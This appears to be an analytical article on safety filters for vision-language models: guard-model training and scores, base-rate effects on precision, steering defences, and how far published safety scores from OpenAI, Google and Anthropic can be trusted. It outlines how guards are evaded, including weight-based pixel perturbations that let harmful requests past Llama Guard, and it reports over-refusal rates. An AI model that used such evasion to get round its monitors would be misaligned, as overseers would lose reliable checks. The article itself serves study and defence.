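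That calculation assumes the filter catches attacks that fool the model as often as it catches others. It may well catch them less often, because an input that hides its purpose from one system often hides it from another. The only way to find out is to test the layers together. OpenAI did this for Astra's cyber and biological safeguards, using attackers who could read the model's reasoning and the internal policies. The attackers found new ways to get help developing exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. Four outside companies found no attack that was both broad enough and capable enough to meet the severity criteria. OpenAI expects any model of this kind to be vulnerable to some attacks that work across many requests, and says it aims to make them slow and costly to find.

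The reply therefore rebuts the claim that users of OpenAI's service are as exposed as the model's own scores suggest. It doesn't make a fixed set of test inputs a better measure of the model. It also doesn't hold for anyone who runs a downloaded model without filters, since an attacker with the same weights can calculate pixel changes against it for as long as they like.

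## Filters and other safeguards at the time of the answer

A company that runs a vision-language model as a service can restrict it with filters and other safeguards, without changing the model's weights. Most of these safeguards are quicker to revise than the model is to retrain, but they can delay answers, and any of them can block something harmless.

| Safeguard | What it does | Main extra cost |
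|---|---|---|
| Guard model on the input | Classifies the picture and the request before the model answers | A second model runs on every request |
| Guard model on the output | Classifies the answer, usually together with the request | A second model runs, and the user waits for its verdict |
| Added instructions | Put a reminder of the rules next to the request | A few more tokens to process |
| Second pass | Has the model judge its own answer and replace a harmful one | One to three more runs of the main model |
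| Activation steering | Shifts the model's internal activations away from a harmful direction | Little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals |

A guard's position affects whether a safe completion is possible. When someone photographs two medicine bottles and asks how many tablets would be dangerous, an input guard can only pass or block the question, while an output guard can pass an answer that recommends a poison line and block one that states the dose.

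### How developers train a guard model

Most guard models for pictures are vision-language models fine-tuned to classify content. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Meta built from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. The model receives a numbered list of 13 types of harm, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's, and the conversation with its picture. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated.

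Meta trained the guard on 22,500 examples for judging requests and 40,034 for judging answers. People wrote the requests, Meta's own models wrote harmless and harmful answers, and either people or a larger Llama model labelled the results. To keep the guard from memorising the list of categories, Meta shuffled the category numbers and randomly left out categories that an example didn't violate. Meta also trained it to flag any answer that tries to name a real person from a picture, even if the name is wrong.

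Three measures describe a guard's performance. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags, precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. On Meta's internal test, the results were:

| What the guard judged | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 89.1% | 62.3% | 5.2% |
| The assistant's answer | 96.1% | 91.6% | 1.6% |

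Requests are harder to judge than answers because they can be ambiguous. If a photograph shows several objects and the user asks how to buy "this", the request may be harmful or harmless depending on which object they mean. The answer usually makes this clear, so Chi and colleagues recommend checking the answer in such cases. GPT-4o, given the same categories, caught 84.3% of harmful requests but flagged 48.5% of harmless ones. When GPT-4o refused to classify a request, Meta counted the refusal as an "unsafe" verdict, which probably raised both figures.

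### How the newer guards compare

Llama Guard 3 Vision did much worse on other researchers' tests. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, handles both text alone and text with images. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes it as a 12-billion-parameter model that Meta cut down from Llama 4 Scout. Google's ShieldGemma 2 checks images for sexual, dangerous and violent content.

Two papers compare these guards with newer ones. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeAtlas Guard, and *SingGuard* (Ant Group, 2026) introduces the guard that rated the answers in ContraSafe-VL. The table gives average F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall.

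| Guard | SafeAtlas-VL, seven tests with pictures | SingGuard, eight tests with pictures and text | SingGuard, six tests with pictures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 28.7 | 41.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.1 | 50.3 | 66.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | – | 74.3 | 70.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 73.6 | 64.8 | 85.7 |
| LLaVAShield | 68.6 | 88.4 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5.1, a general model | – | 83.5 | 81.1 |
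| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 79.7 | – | – |
| SingGuard-8B | – | 90.9 | 91.0 |

Each guard ranks first in its own paper and was not tested in the other. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of tests. LLaVAShield scored 20 points higher in SingGuard's comparison than in the other paper's, but two of SingGuard's eight tests came from a dataset that LLaVAShield's own developers built, and it scored 99 and 97 on those. Ant Group trained SingGuard on the training portions of several datasets and then tested it on their test portions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained on none of the other benchmarks, though they used validation data from some of them to set thresholds, so their 79.7 is probably a better guide to how a guard performs on unfamiliar material.

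SafeAtlas Guard returns more than a yes or no. It assigns probabilities to five levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, and converts them into a score:

score = 100 × (average level − 1) / 4

If the guard gives a probability of 0.5 to level 2 and 0.5 to level 3, the average level is 2.5 and the score is 37.5. A developer could block weapons requests that score above 30 and rude jokes only above 80 without retraining the guard. The score ranks items reliably only when their scores are fairly far apart. People agreed with the guard's ordering 34% of the time when two items were less than 5 points apart, and 97% of the time when the gap was 50 points or more. Many of the disagreements on close pairs were ties.

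Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes longer. According to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), small guards that returned only a label came within a point of a reasoning guard on harmful text requests (78.0 against 78.7). But on a set of harmful images, the reasoning guard scored 70.9 and a label-only guard scored 65.5, so the delay seems easier to justify for images than for text.

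F1 is a poor measure of false alarms when most of a test is harmful. MM-SafetyBench and VLSBench contain only unsafe requests, so a guard that flagged every request would score 100. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and guards directly for false alarms. They replaced pictures with blank ones and text with repeated filler, so that nothing harmful remained. They also paired ordinary pictures with wording typical of known attacks. They report that the guards often flagged both kinds of input, which suggests that the guards rely partly on superficial patterns, as models trained on VLGuard did.

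### What a flag means when harm is rare

A guard's precision on a test can be a poor guide to its precision in use, because precision depends on how common harm is:

precision = (harmful share × recall) / (harmful share × recall + harmless share × false-alarm rate)

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the guard flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged requests, or about 9%, are harmful.

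Llama Guard 3 Vision's precision on answers, 96.1% in Meta's test, would also fall if harmful answers were rarer. Its recall and false-alarm rate imply that about 30% of the answers in the test were harmful. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful and the two rates stayed the same, only about 5% of the answers it flagged would be harmful.

A service that blocked everything the first guard flagged would turn away more than ten harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. It could instead send flagged requests to a slower, more careful check. If a second guard had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 90 of the 95 harmful requests and 10 of the 999 harmless ones. Precision would rise to 90%, but the share of harmful requests caught would fall from 95% to 90%. The second guard would run on only about 1% of requests. If both guards react to the same alarming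 words, the second will remove far fewer false positives.

### Guards that read the rules

A picture of a gun may be acceptable on a museum's website but not in an app for children. Llama Guard lets a developer switch off categories, but larger changes to the rules require retraining. A policy-adaptive guard takes a policy written in ordinary language as input along with the picture, so a developer can change the rules by rewriting the policy.

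Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, tested whether guards follow the policy they are given. They had an image editor remove only the offending detail from unsafe pictures, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled about 60 pairs of pictures under five policies, whose full wording is in the paper's supplement. The most permissive policy allows every picture, while the strictest forbids 59% of them, including one of a couple embracing. One policy allows a Nazi flag in a museum exhibit but forbids a hate group's emblem as a profile picture.

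The researchers trained their own guard model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. In the first, they trained it to describe about 100,000 unsafe pictures, because the original model tended to leave out the unsafe details. In the second, they used GRPO and rewarded verdicts that were correct under the supplied policy. On UnsafeBench, which they ran under a single policy, F1 rose from 41.7 to 67.0 after the first stage and to 72.2 after the second. The model's average score on general tests fell from 56.9 to 53.1.

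The results on the five policies are much less impressive. ShieldGemma 2 scored 27.5, and QwenGuard-7B, which its developers had fine-tuned on fixed categories, scored 32.8. Piao and colleagues' best version, which skipped the first stage, scored 49.4, but the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.7 with no guard training. With so few pictures, that difference is not meaningful. Their training preserved the model's ability to follow an unfamiliar policy, which ordinary guard training had damaged, but hardly improved that ability. In the most extreme case, supervised training on the permissive policy produced a guard that labelled every picture safe under every policy.

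SingGuard's developers trained the guard on the same content under several versions of the rules. Adding an exemption to a rule could make an unsafe example safe, so the guard couldn't succeed by memorising labels. When they changed the rules in testing, SingGuard's slow mode reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests 28 policies, also found existing guards brittle when the policy changed.

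In slow mode, SingGuard checks each rule in turn before it gives a verdict. In fast mode, it answers at once. A hybrid mode starts with a quick verdict and keeps it only if the guard is confident enough:

confidence = probability of the chosen label / (probability of "safe" + probability of "unsafe")

If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.6 and "safe" 0.2, confidence is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.9, the guard would go on to check the rules. Most requests are clear enough to skip this slower check, which saves time, but the guard also skips it when it is confident but wrong.

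### Filters in Google's and OpenAI's services

Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes several safeguards for businesses that build on Gemini. A filter against child sexual abuse material and copied text is always on. Businesses can also set thresholds for sexual, hateful, harassing and dangerous content, but these configurable filters check only responses, not requests. Google describes them as robust against jailbreaks because they are separate from the model. This separation helps against attacks aimed only at the model, but attackers can also target the filters.

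For rules that these categories don't cover, Google suggests using Gemini as a filter. The business writes its policy into the instructions for a fast, cheap version of Gemini, then asks that model whether an input or output is safe. The filter can read text, images, video and sound together, so it could in principle detect joint harm. Google lists extra cost and delay as drawbacks and calls missed harm "extremely rare", without giving a figure. The filter also depends on the model following its instructions, and Google warns that Gemini models sometimes fail to do this.

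*ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system with more layers, whose final check judges a generated picture instead of a written answer. First, a language model checks the request against OpenAI's policy and can refuse it. A separate multimodal reasoning model then checks all the text and images going into the image generator and can block them. The same reasoning model checks any picture the generator produces before the user sees it. Checking the words and the uploaded picture together matters because an ordinary portrait and a short editing instruction can add up to a request for a sexual deepfake.

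OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models tested, 77.0% of the prompts produced a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe image that the user would have seen. If every blocked request would otherwise have produced an unsafe image, the safeguards stopped about 95% of the unsafe images. The same calculation gives 99% for sexual content but only 78% for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing.

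The previous version showed unsafe images for 1.64% of prompts, but the improvement isn't statistically significant. OpenAI also counts every blocked prompt as a success and reports no matching test on harmless prompts, so these results give no false-alarm rate.

### Changing how the model answers

Some safeguards reuse the main model instead of adding a guard. Gou and colleagues introduced one called ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On") in 2024. The model first answers normally, then judges whether its own answer is harmful. If it is, the model describes the picture and answers again from the description alone. This relies on the transfer gap, since models refuse harmful text more reliably than harmful pictures. Gou and colleagues reported large gains in safety for LLaVA-1.5 and little change on ordinary tests.

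ECSO runs the model twice for a harmless request and four times for a flagged one. A description also loses some of the image's detail, so a user whose harmless question is wrongly flagged gets an answer based on less information. ECSO doesn't help if the model doesn't flag its own harmful first answer, and a model that suggests star jumps beside a cliff may well rate that advice as harmless.

AdaShield, also from 2024, adds instructions to the request. Its simple version tells the model to check the picture and the text for harm before answering. The adaptive version uses another model to refine a set of such instructions on examples in advance, then picks the one that best fits each request. Its developers reported better resistance to harmful text in images without loss of general ability. It adds little delay because the model still answers once. However, Guo and colleagues argued in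 2025 that defences for vision-language models often make them decline harmless requests too.

Developers can also train the added prompt directly. DAVSP, a method from 2025, places a learned border around the picture and leaves the picture unchanged. Training adjusts the border until harmful and harmless requests produce different activations. Its developers reported that it preserved performance on harmless requests. The border doesn't require running the model an extra time, but it would leave less room for the picture on a model with a fixed image size.

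Tang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyReminder*, noticed that models tricked into a harmful answer often add a warning at the end. They concluded that the model could still detect the harm but had not done so partway through the answer. Their method checks for harm after every 16 tokens. It adds four learned vectors to the text so far, and a small classifier scores the model's activations. If the score passes 0.8, the vectors stay and steer the model into a refusal. Otherwise, the method removes them and the model continues its answer.

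Activation steering changes the activations directly. Developers find a direction that separates attacks from ordinary inputs, much as researchers find the refusal direction, and subtract some of it while the model answers. In a simple version,

new activation = activation − α × max(0, projection) × direction

where the direction has length 1 and α sets the strength. An input with a negative projection is unaffected. With α = 1, an input with a projection of 4 loses its whole component along the direction. This takes very little time, but a direction that appears in attacks may also carry information that the model needs for ordinary questions.

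Tang and colleagues compared several of these methods on two models. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers across six tests, three of which use attacks designed to elicit such answers. The ordinary questions come from MM-Vet.

| Safeguard | Harmful answers, LLaVA-1.5 / Qwen2-VL | Ordinary questions refused | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% / 50.0% | 2.3% / 3.7% | 27.9 / 52.3 |
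| Fixed written reminder | 60.8% / 29.7% | 1.4% / 5.5% | 27.6 / 55.9 |
| Cleaning the text and picture first (BlueSuffix) | 42.5% / 15.3% | 7.8% / 35.8% | 15.6 / 13.4 |
| Activation steering (ASTRA) | 13.3% / 7.8% | 1.8% / 4.1% | 27.8 / 56.2 |
| SafetyReminder | 5.0% / 4.7% | 3.7% / 4.1% | 28.0 / 52.6 |

The written reminder helped against plain harmful requests but did almost nothing against pictures with altered pixels, which still worked on Qwen2-VL 95% of the time. Activation steering cut that success rate to 3%. It was less effective against ordinary harmful requests, and LLaVA-1.5 still gave harmful answers to 31% of those in SPA-VL. Steering also lowered Qwen2-VL's mathematics score from 49 to 30, a loss hidden by the model's higher average score. Cleaning the inputs reduced helpfulness by far the most.

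SafetyReminder has the best safety results, but MM-Vet contains few questions that sound alarming, so the small rise in refusals probably understates how often the method would make a model refuse harmless questions. The tests also used existing attacks that hadn't been adapted to defeat the reminder. The method makes about 16 checks in a 256-token answer. Tang and colleagues chose this interval as a compromise, because more frequent checks caught more harm but slowed the model considerably. Since the method steps in only after the model has begun to write, an app that displays words as they appear could show the user the start of a harmful answer.

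### Do the model and the filter miss the same requests?

Adding a filter to a trained model helps only if it catches requests that the model gets wrong:

share that both miss = share the model misses × share of those that the filter also misses

Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 3% of harmful requests and the filter misses 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, 0.3% of harmful requests get past both. If the filter misses every request that the model answers harmfully, 3% get past both and the filter adds nothing. If it misses 40% of those requests, 1.2% get past both, four times the rate under independence.

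Guards may fail on the same inputs as the models they protect. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that guards struggle with harm spread across picture and text and with elaborate attacks, which also cause trouble for the models. Many guards are also built from models similar to those they protect. Meta made Llama Guard 4 from a Llama 4 model, and SafeAtlas Guard started from Qwen3-VL. If a guard and a model share an image encoder, an altered picture that misleads one seems more likely to mislead the other, though none of these studies measured this.

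Other evidence suggests that the overlap is far from complete. The three guards that Wang, Zhu and colleagues used to label their data often disagreed about the same request or answer. However, some of that disagreement reflects different standards rather than independent mistakes, and the comparison is between guards, not between a guard and the model it protects.

Chi and colleagues' attacks on Llama Guard 3 Vision give better evidence about where to put a filter. With no attack, the guard passed 21% of harmful requests as safe. When the researchers used its weights to alter the picture, changing each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 levels, it passed 70%. The same kind of attack raised the share of harmful answers it passed from 6% to only 22%, or 27% with no limit on the changes. When judging answers, the guard relied mainly on the answer's text, which the altered picture couldn't change.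 A guard that checks answers is therefore less likely than one that checks requests to fail along with the model when someone tampers with a picture. The researchers used 100 conversations and attacked only the guard, so their test doesn't show how often one picture would defeat both the guard and the model.

To measure the overlap, a developer could collect the model's harmful answers and count how many the filter passed. None of these studies reports that count for a vision-language model that writes text. The count would need to include joint harm, where an answer is harmful only in combination with the image, because a filter that checks only the text can miss it. For example, "Try some star jumps" is harmless as text, and a filter can detect the danger only if it also processes the picture, which shows a cliff.

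## What published safety scores for image inputs show

Developers publish safety test results in system cards, usually as one percentage for each type of harm. This score is the share of test answers that a judge accepts. It depends on the requests in the test, the version of the system that answers them, the judge, and the rule for counting results, so changing any of these can change the score even if the model's weights stay the same.

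### What goes into a safety score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives three different results for child safety. When testers sent single harmful requests, the model responded harmlessly every time. In longer conversations, another Claude model played a user who gradually steered towards something harmful, and Opus 5 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 86% of them. The figure was 99% with the system message that Anthropic uses in its consumer service.

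How failures are counted matters most in conversations. Anthropic counts a whole conversation as a failure if it contains one bad response, while OpenAI reports the share of individual messages that comply in its simulated conversations about mental health. If 98% of messages are safe and failures are independent, only 82% of ten-message conversations are safe throughout.

The choice of judge can affect the score even more. Suppose a model answers the question about the two medicine bottles with a safe completion that recommends calling a poison helpline and leaves out the dangerous dose. A judge that looks for refusals would count this as a failure because the model didn't decline. A judge that checks the answer against the developer's policy would probably accept it. A judge that requires answers to be both safe and useful would probably accept it too, but would reject a bare refusal.

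The table shows how the three judges score 100 invented answers to requests like this one. Of the answers, 60 are bare refusals, 30 are safe completions and 10 give the dangerous dose.

| What the judge asks | Bare refusals (60) | Safe completions (30) | Dose given (10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | 60% |
| Does the policy allow the answer? | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | 90% |
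| Is the answer both safe and useful? | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected | 30% |

In 2023, OpenAI reported the share of requests that GPT-4V refused, which was 97.2%. Its current image tests instead count any response that its policies don't forbid as a pass. The difference between the old and new figures therefore doesn't measure progress.

### OpenAI's image tests

OpenAI tests its models on forbidden requests that combine text and an image, without the filters that surround the models in its products. It introduced the test set with ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three models, including the flagship Sol and the cheaper Luna. In August, OpenAI updated Sol and Luna in ChatGPT and published new results in *GPT-5.6* (2026). The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow.

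| Type of request | GPT-5.5 (July card) | Sol, July | Sol, August | Luna, July | Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Extremism | 98.6% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 96.6% | 93.0% |
| Self-harm | 98.3% | 98.9% | 92.3% | 99.0% | 90.9% |
| Erotic content | 98.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.4% |

Sol's rate of unsafe answers on self-harm was 1.1% in July and 7.7% in August. The August version was a different model, and OpenAI tested it at the lowest reasoning setting it offers, where the model spends the least time reasoning before it answers. OpenAI chose that setting because it accounts for the vast majority of use. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards because its test sets and graders change.

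The reasoning setting probably explains a good part of the difference. There is a similar gap between GPT-5.5, which scored 98.3% on self-harm in the July card, and the newest version of its quick-answering counterpart, GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 93.8% in the August card. The lower figures were the relevant ones for someone who used ChatGPT in August. The July versions remained in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work.

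In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these image tests. Astra scored lower on hate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If the comparison was with the July version of Sol, which scored 99.9% on hate, Astra had almost no room to improve there.

A result that isn't statistically significant may still reflect a real change. Unsafe answers on extremism rose from 1.4% with GPT-5.5 to 2.5% with the July version of Sol, but OpenAI judged none of the falls in score in that table significant. A test at the usual 5% level would need about 2,500 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small, treating the two runs as independent. Several changes that are each too small to establish can also add up to one that matters. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 0.5% of the extremism requests, so the rate rose from 0.5%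 to 2.5% over two releases.

### Saturation and harder tests

A test is saturated when nearly every model scores close to the maximum, so it can no longer show which models are safer. OpenAI's older text tests became saturated, and it replaced them with Production Benchmarks, which are built from difficult conversations resembling those in its products, particularly ones where its existing models didn't yet respond well. OpenAI still uses the older set for image inputs in its 2026 system cards.

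As a result, Sol appears to be safer with pictures than with text. These are the July scores.

| Subject | Text, harder test | Text with image, older test |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Extremism | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| Self-harm | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| Sexual or erotic content | 94.8% | 98.6% |

These scores don't show that the transfer gap has closed or reversed, because OpenAI selected the text conversations that models struggled with, and there is no sign that it selected the image requests the same way. Measuring the gap requires testing the same requests in both text and image form.

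The harder tests can still show differences between models. On gore, Sol scored 70.8%, down from 80.0% for GPT-5.5, a drop that a test with scores near 99% might not have shown. But the harder tests can be small. All the text scores for extremism in the July and August cards are consistent with a set of 53 conversations (52 out of 53 is 98.1%, and 51 is 96.2%). OpenAI doesn't give the number, but if it is 53, one answer changes the score by almost two points. The image test on hate must be much larger, because a score of 99.9% requires at least 667 answers.

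The harder tests also don't estimate how often ordinary users receive a forbidden answer. OpenAI estimates this by replaying a sample of users' past conversations with GPT-5.5. It has Sol write a new final reply to each conversation, then classifies the replies automatically. This method predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI checked the method by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones.

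This is probably the most useful kind of safety figure that OpenAI publishes, but it excludes every conversation that contains an image. The published scores therefore show how Sol handles requests with images that OpenAI chose for a test, but not how often it gives harmful answers to people who send ordinary photographs.

Results from simulated conversations and from real use can differ. In August, OpenAI found that Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm, where 90.1% of Sol's messages complied, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant. In experiments with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses. It said it would investigate the discrepancy.

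### Google reports changes instead of levels

Google's model cards have a row called "Image to Text Safety", which comes from an automatic test of whether a model's answers to requests with images follow Google's safety policies. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), those policies cover child sexual abuse, hate, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The cards give only the change in score from an earlier model.

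A minus in either column below is an improvement, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) marks safety and unjustified refusals "Lower is better". It gives the unit as percentage points. The sign is easy to misread, since Google describes the figures as increases or decreases "in performance". The footnote in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains the sign only for tone, where a plus is an improvement.

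The remaining rows come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

| Model | Compared with | Image safety violations | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.5 Pro | +3.1 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 Pro | −0.33 | −0.08 |
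| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.5 Flash-Lite | −21.7 | −14.41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | 0 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | 0 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | 0 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | 0.0 | +1.1 |

A change of zero doesn't show how safe a model is, because its failure rate could have stayed at 1% or at 30%. But a 21.7-point improvement is possible only if the predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, failed at least 21.7% of the time, so that model must have done rather badly on this test.

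Text safety doesn't automatically carry over to images. In Gemini 3 Pro's row, text violations fell by 10.4 points while image violations rose by 3.1. Google DeepMind still summarised the model as outperforming its predecessor on safety and described the increase as "non-egregious".

Unjustified refusals rise with every release in the last four rows. The increases total about 3 points, but this is only a rough guide because Google revises its tests between cards. Google describes such refusals as low in each card but gives no starting level, so outsiders can't tell what the rate is.

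Gemini 4 Argon is a newer and larger model. In his post *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi summarises its model card's results on safety, tone and refusals as "number is better". He found Google DeepMind's much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) frustrating because he often couldn't tell what its scores meant.

### Anthropic gives no separate image score

Anthropic tests its models with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 96.34% of them without a system message and to 98.54% in the consumer service. The model's system card gives no separate result for requests that contain images. Its multimodal section covers abilities such as reading charts, so it doesn't show whether Opus 5 is as safe with images as with text.

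Anthropic publishes over-refusal as an absolute rate. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects without a system message and 0.47% in the consumer service, which uses one. The system message seems to have cut harmful responses by more than half while making wrong refusals about five times as common, though still rare. The comparison isn't exact, because the model always reasoned before answering in the consumer service but only did so part of the time in the test without a system message.

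Opus 5 was slightly more likely to give a harmful response than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which scored 97.46% without a system message. But Opus 4.8 refused 0.35% of the harmless requests. Anthropic traced the drop in safety mainly to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that gave too much practical detail, such as personal numerical targets for someone with an eating disorder. These answers are failed attempts at safe completion, and a score that counted only refusals would not distinguish them from successful ones.

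### Why the three companies can't be ranked

OpenAI's Sol scored 98.9% on requests with images about one subject, self-harm. Opus 5's 96.34% is an average across 16 areas, and there is no way to tell what share of those requests had images, if any. The two scores therefore don't show that OpenAI's model is safer. Google's figures can't be compared with either score because they are changes in scores rather than the scores themselves.

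Converting all three scores to the same unit wouldn't make them comparable either. Each company tests with its own private requests, so one company's test may be easier than another's. The companies also have different rules. An answer about a contested medical treatment could violate Google's policy on scientific consensus but be acceptable under another company's rules.

The tests also measure over-refusal differently. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is more helpful on legitimate ones. OpenAI counts unnecessary or judgmental warnings as a fault, while Anthropic counts only requests that the model declines to engage with. DUAL-Bench treats a description with a warning as the ideal response to an image of a harmful instruction. Such a response could therefore lower a model's score in OpenAI's test, have no effect in Anthropic's and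 get the top score in DUAL-Bench. None of the three companies' cards gives a separate over-refusal rate for requests with images.

The scores are more useful for comparing one company's models within a single card, where the requests and the judge are usually the same. Even then, a company's scores may improve partly because it trained its models on material similar to its own test.

### Where independent tests disagree

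Independent researchers often report much worse results than developers do. OpenAI's image scores for GPT-5.6 Sol are nearly all above 95%, but in Barrios and Barrios's test on MSSBench, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly labelled only 63.5% of the dangerous scenes.

The scores most likely differ because OpenAI's image tests use requests that its policies forbid, while MSSBench tests joint harm. The tasks (labelling scenes versus answering users) and model versions also differ. The results don't contradict each other, but a score of 99% on forbidden requests is very weak evidence of how a model handles joint harm, as VLSU's results for older models also suggest.

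In the Apple and University of California study, Gemini 3.5 Flash was one of the five models that refused less often when the answer was a point or a box. Google DeepMind reported no change in the model's image safety compared with its predecessor. Both findings can be true, because the researchers compared two ways of asking the same model for help.

The published scores differ most sharply on over-refusal. Anthropic's rates for its recent models are mostly below 1%, but in Zhang, Feng and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of harmless but alarming requests, and far more with a blank image attached. The requests, the judge or the age of the model could explain the gap between Anthropic's figures and the 12%, but they can't explain the effect of the blank image, because the researchers changed nothing else. A single over-refusal rate would hide this problem, and Anthropic could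 easily check for it by running its harmless requests again with a blank image.

### How far to trust the judge

Automatic judges make mistakes, and the mistakes matter more as scores approach 100%. The rate of unsafe answers that a test reports is

measured rate = u × r + (1 − u) × f

where u is the true share of unsafe answers, r is the judge's recall and f is its false-alarm rate.

Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, the measured unsafe rate is 0.8% + 0.99% = 1.79%, and more than half of the flagged answers are safe. If the true rate doubles to 2%, the measured rate rises only to 2.58%. A model that never gave an unsafe answer would still score 99%. With a judge like this, most differences between scores of 98% and 99.9% would be impossible to interpret.

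Repeated attempts make a false flag more likely. If its errors were independent, the same judge would fail a perfectly safe model in 63% of runs that allow 100 attempts. OpenAI acknowledges this problem for its tests with many attempts, where both the model and the grader have to withstand every attack.

Comparisons with human judgments suggest that automated judges are reliable on clear cases and much less reliable on close ones. SafeAtlas Guard's rankings showed this pattern, as did MSSBench's automatic grading, which *Think in Safety* criticised for marking down helpful answers that mentioned a risk. Safe completions are often close cases, so judges probably make the most errors on the answers that developers now want their models to give.

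Google's staff review answers that its automatic tests flag. Google DeepMind reports that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. This is reassuring about the worst cases, but a false positive is the automatic judge's mistake while a mild violation is the model's, and Google doesn't say how many there were of each. Reviewing only flagged answers also misses harmful ones that the judge accepted. To estimate how many there are, people would have to read a random sample of accepted answers together with the images.
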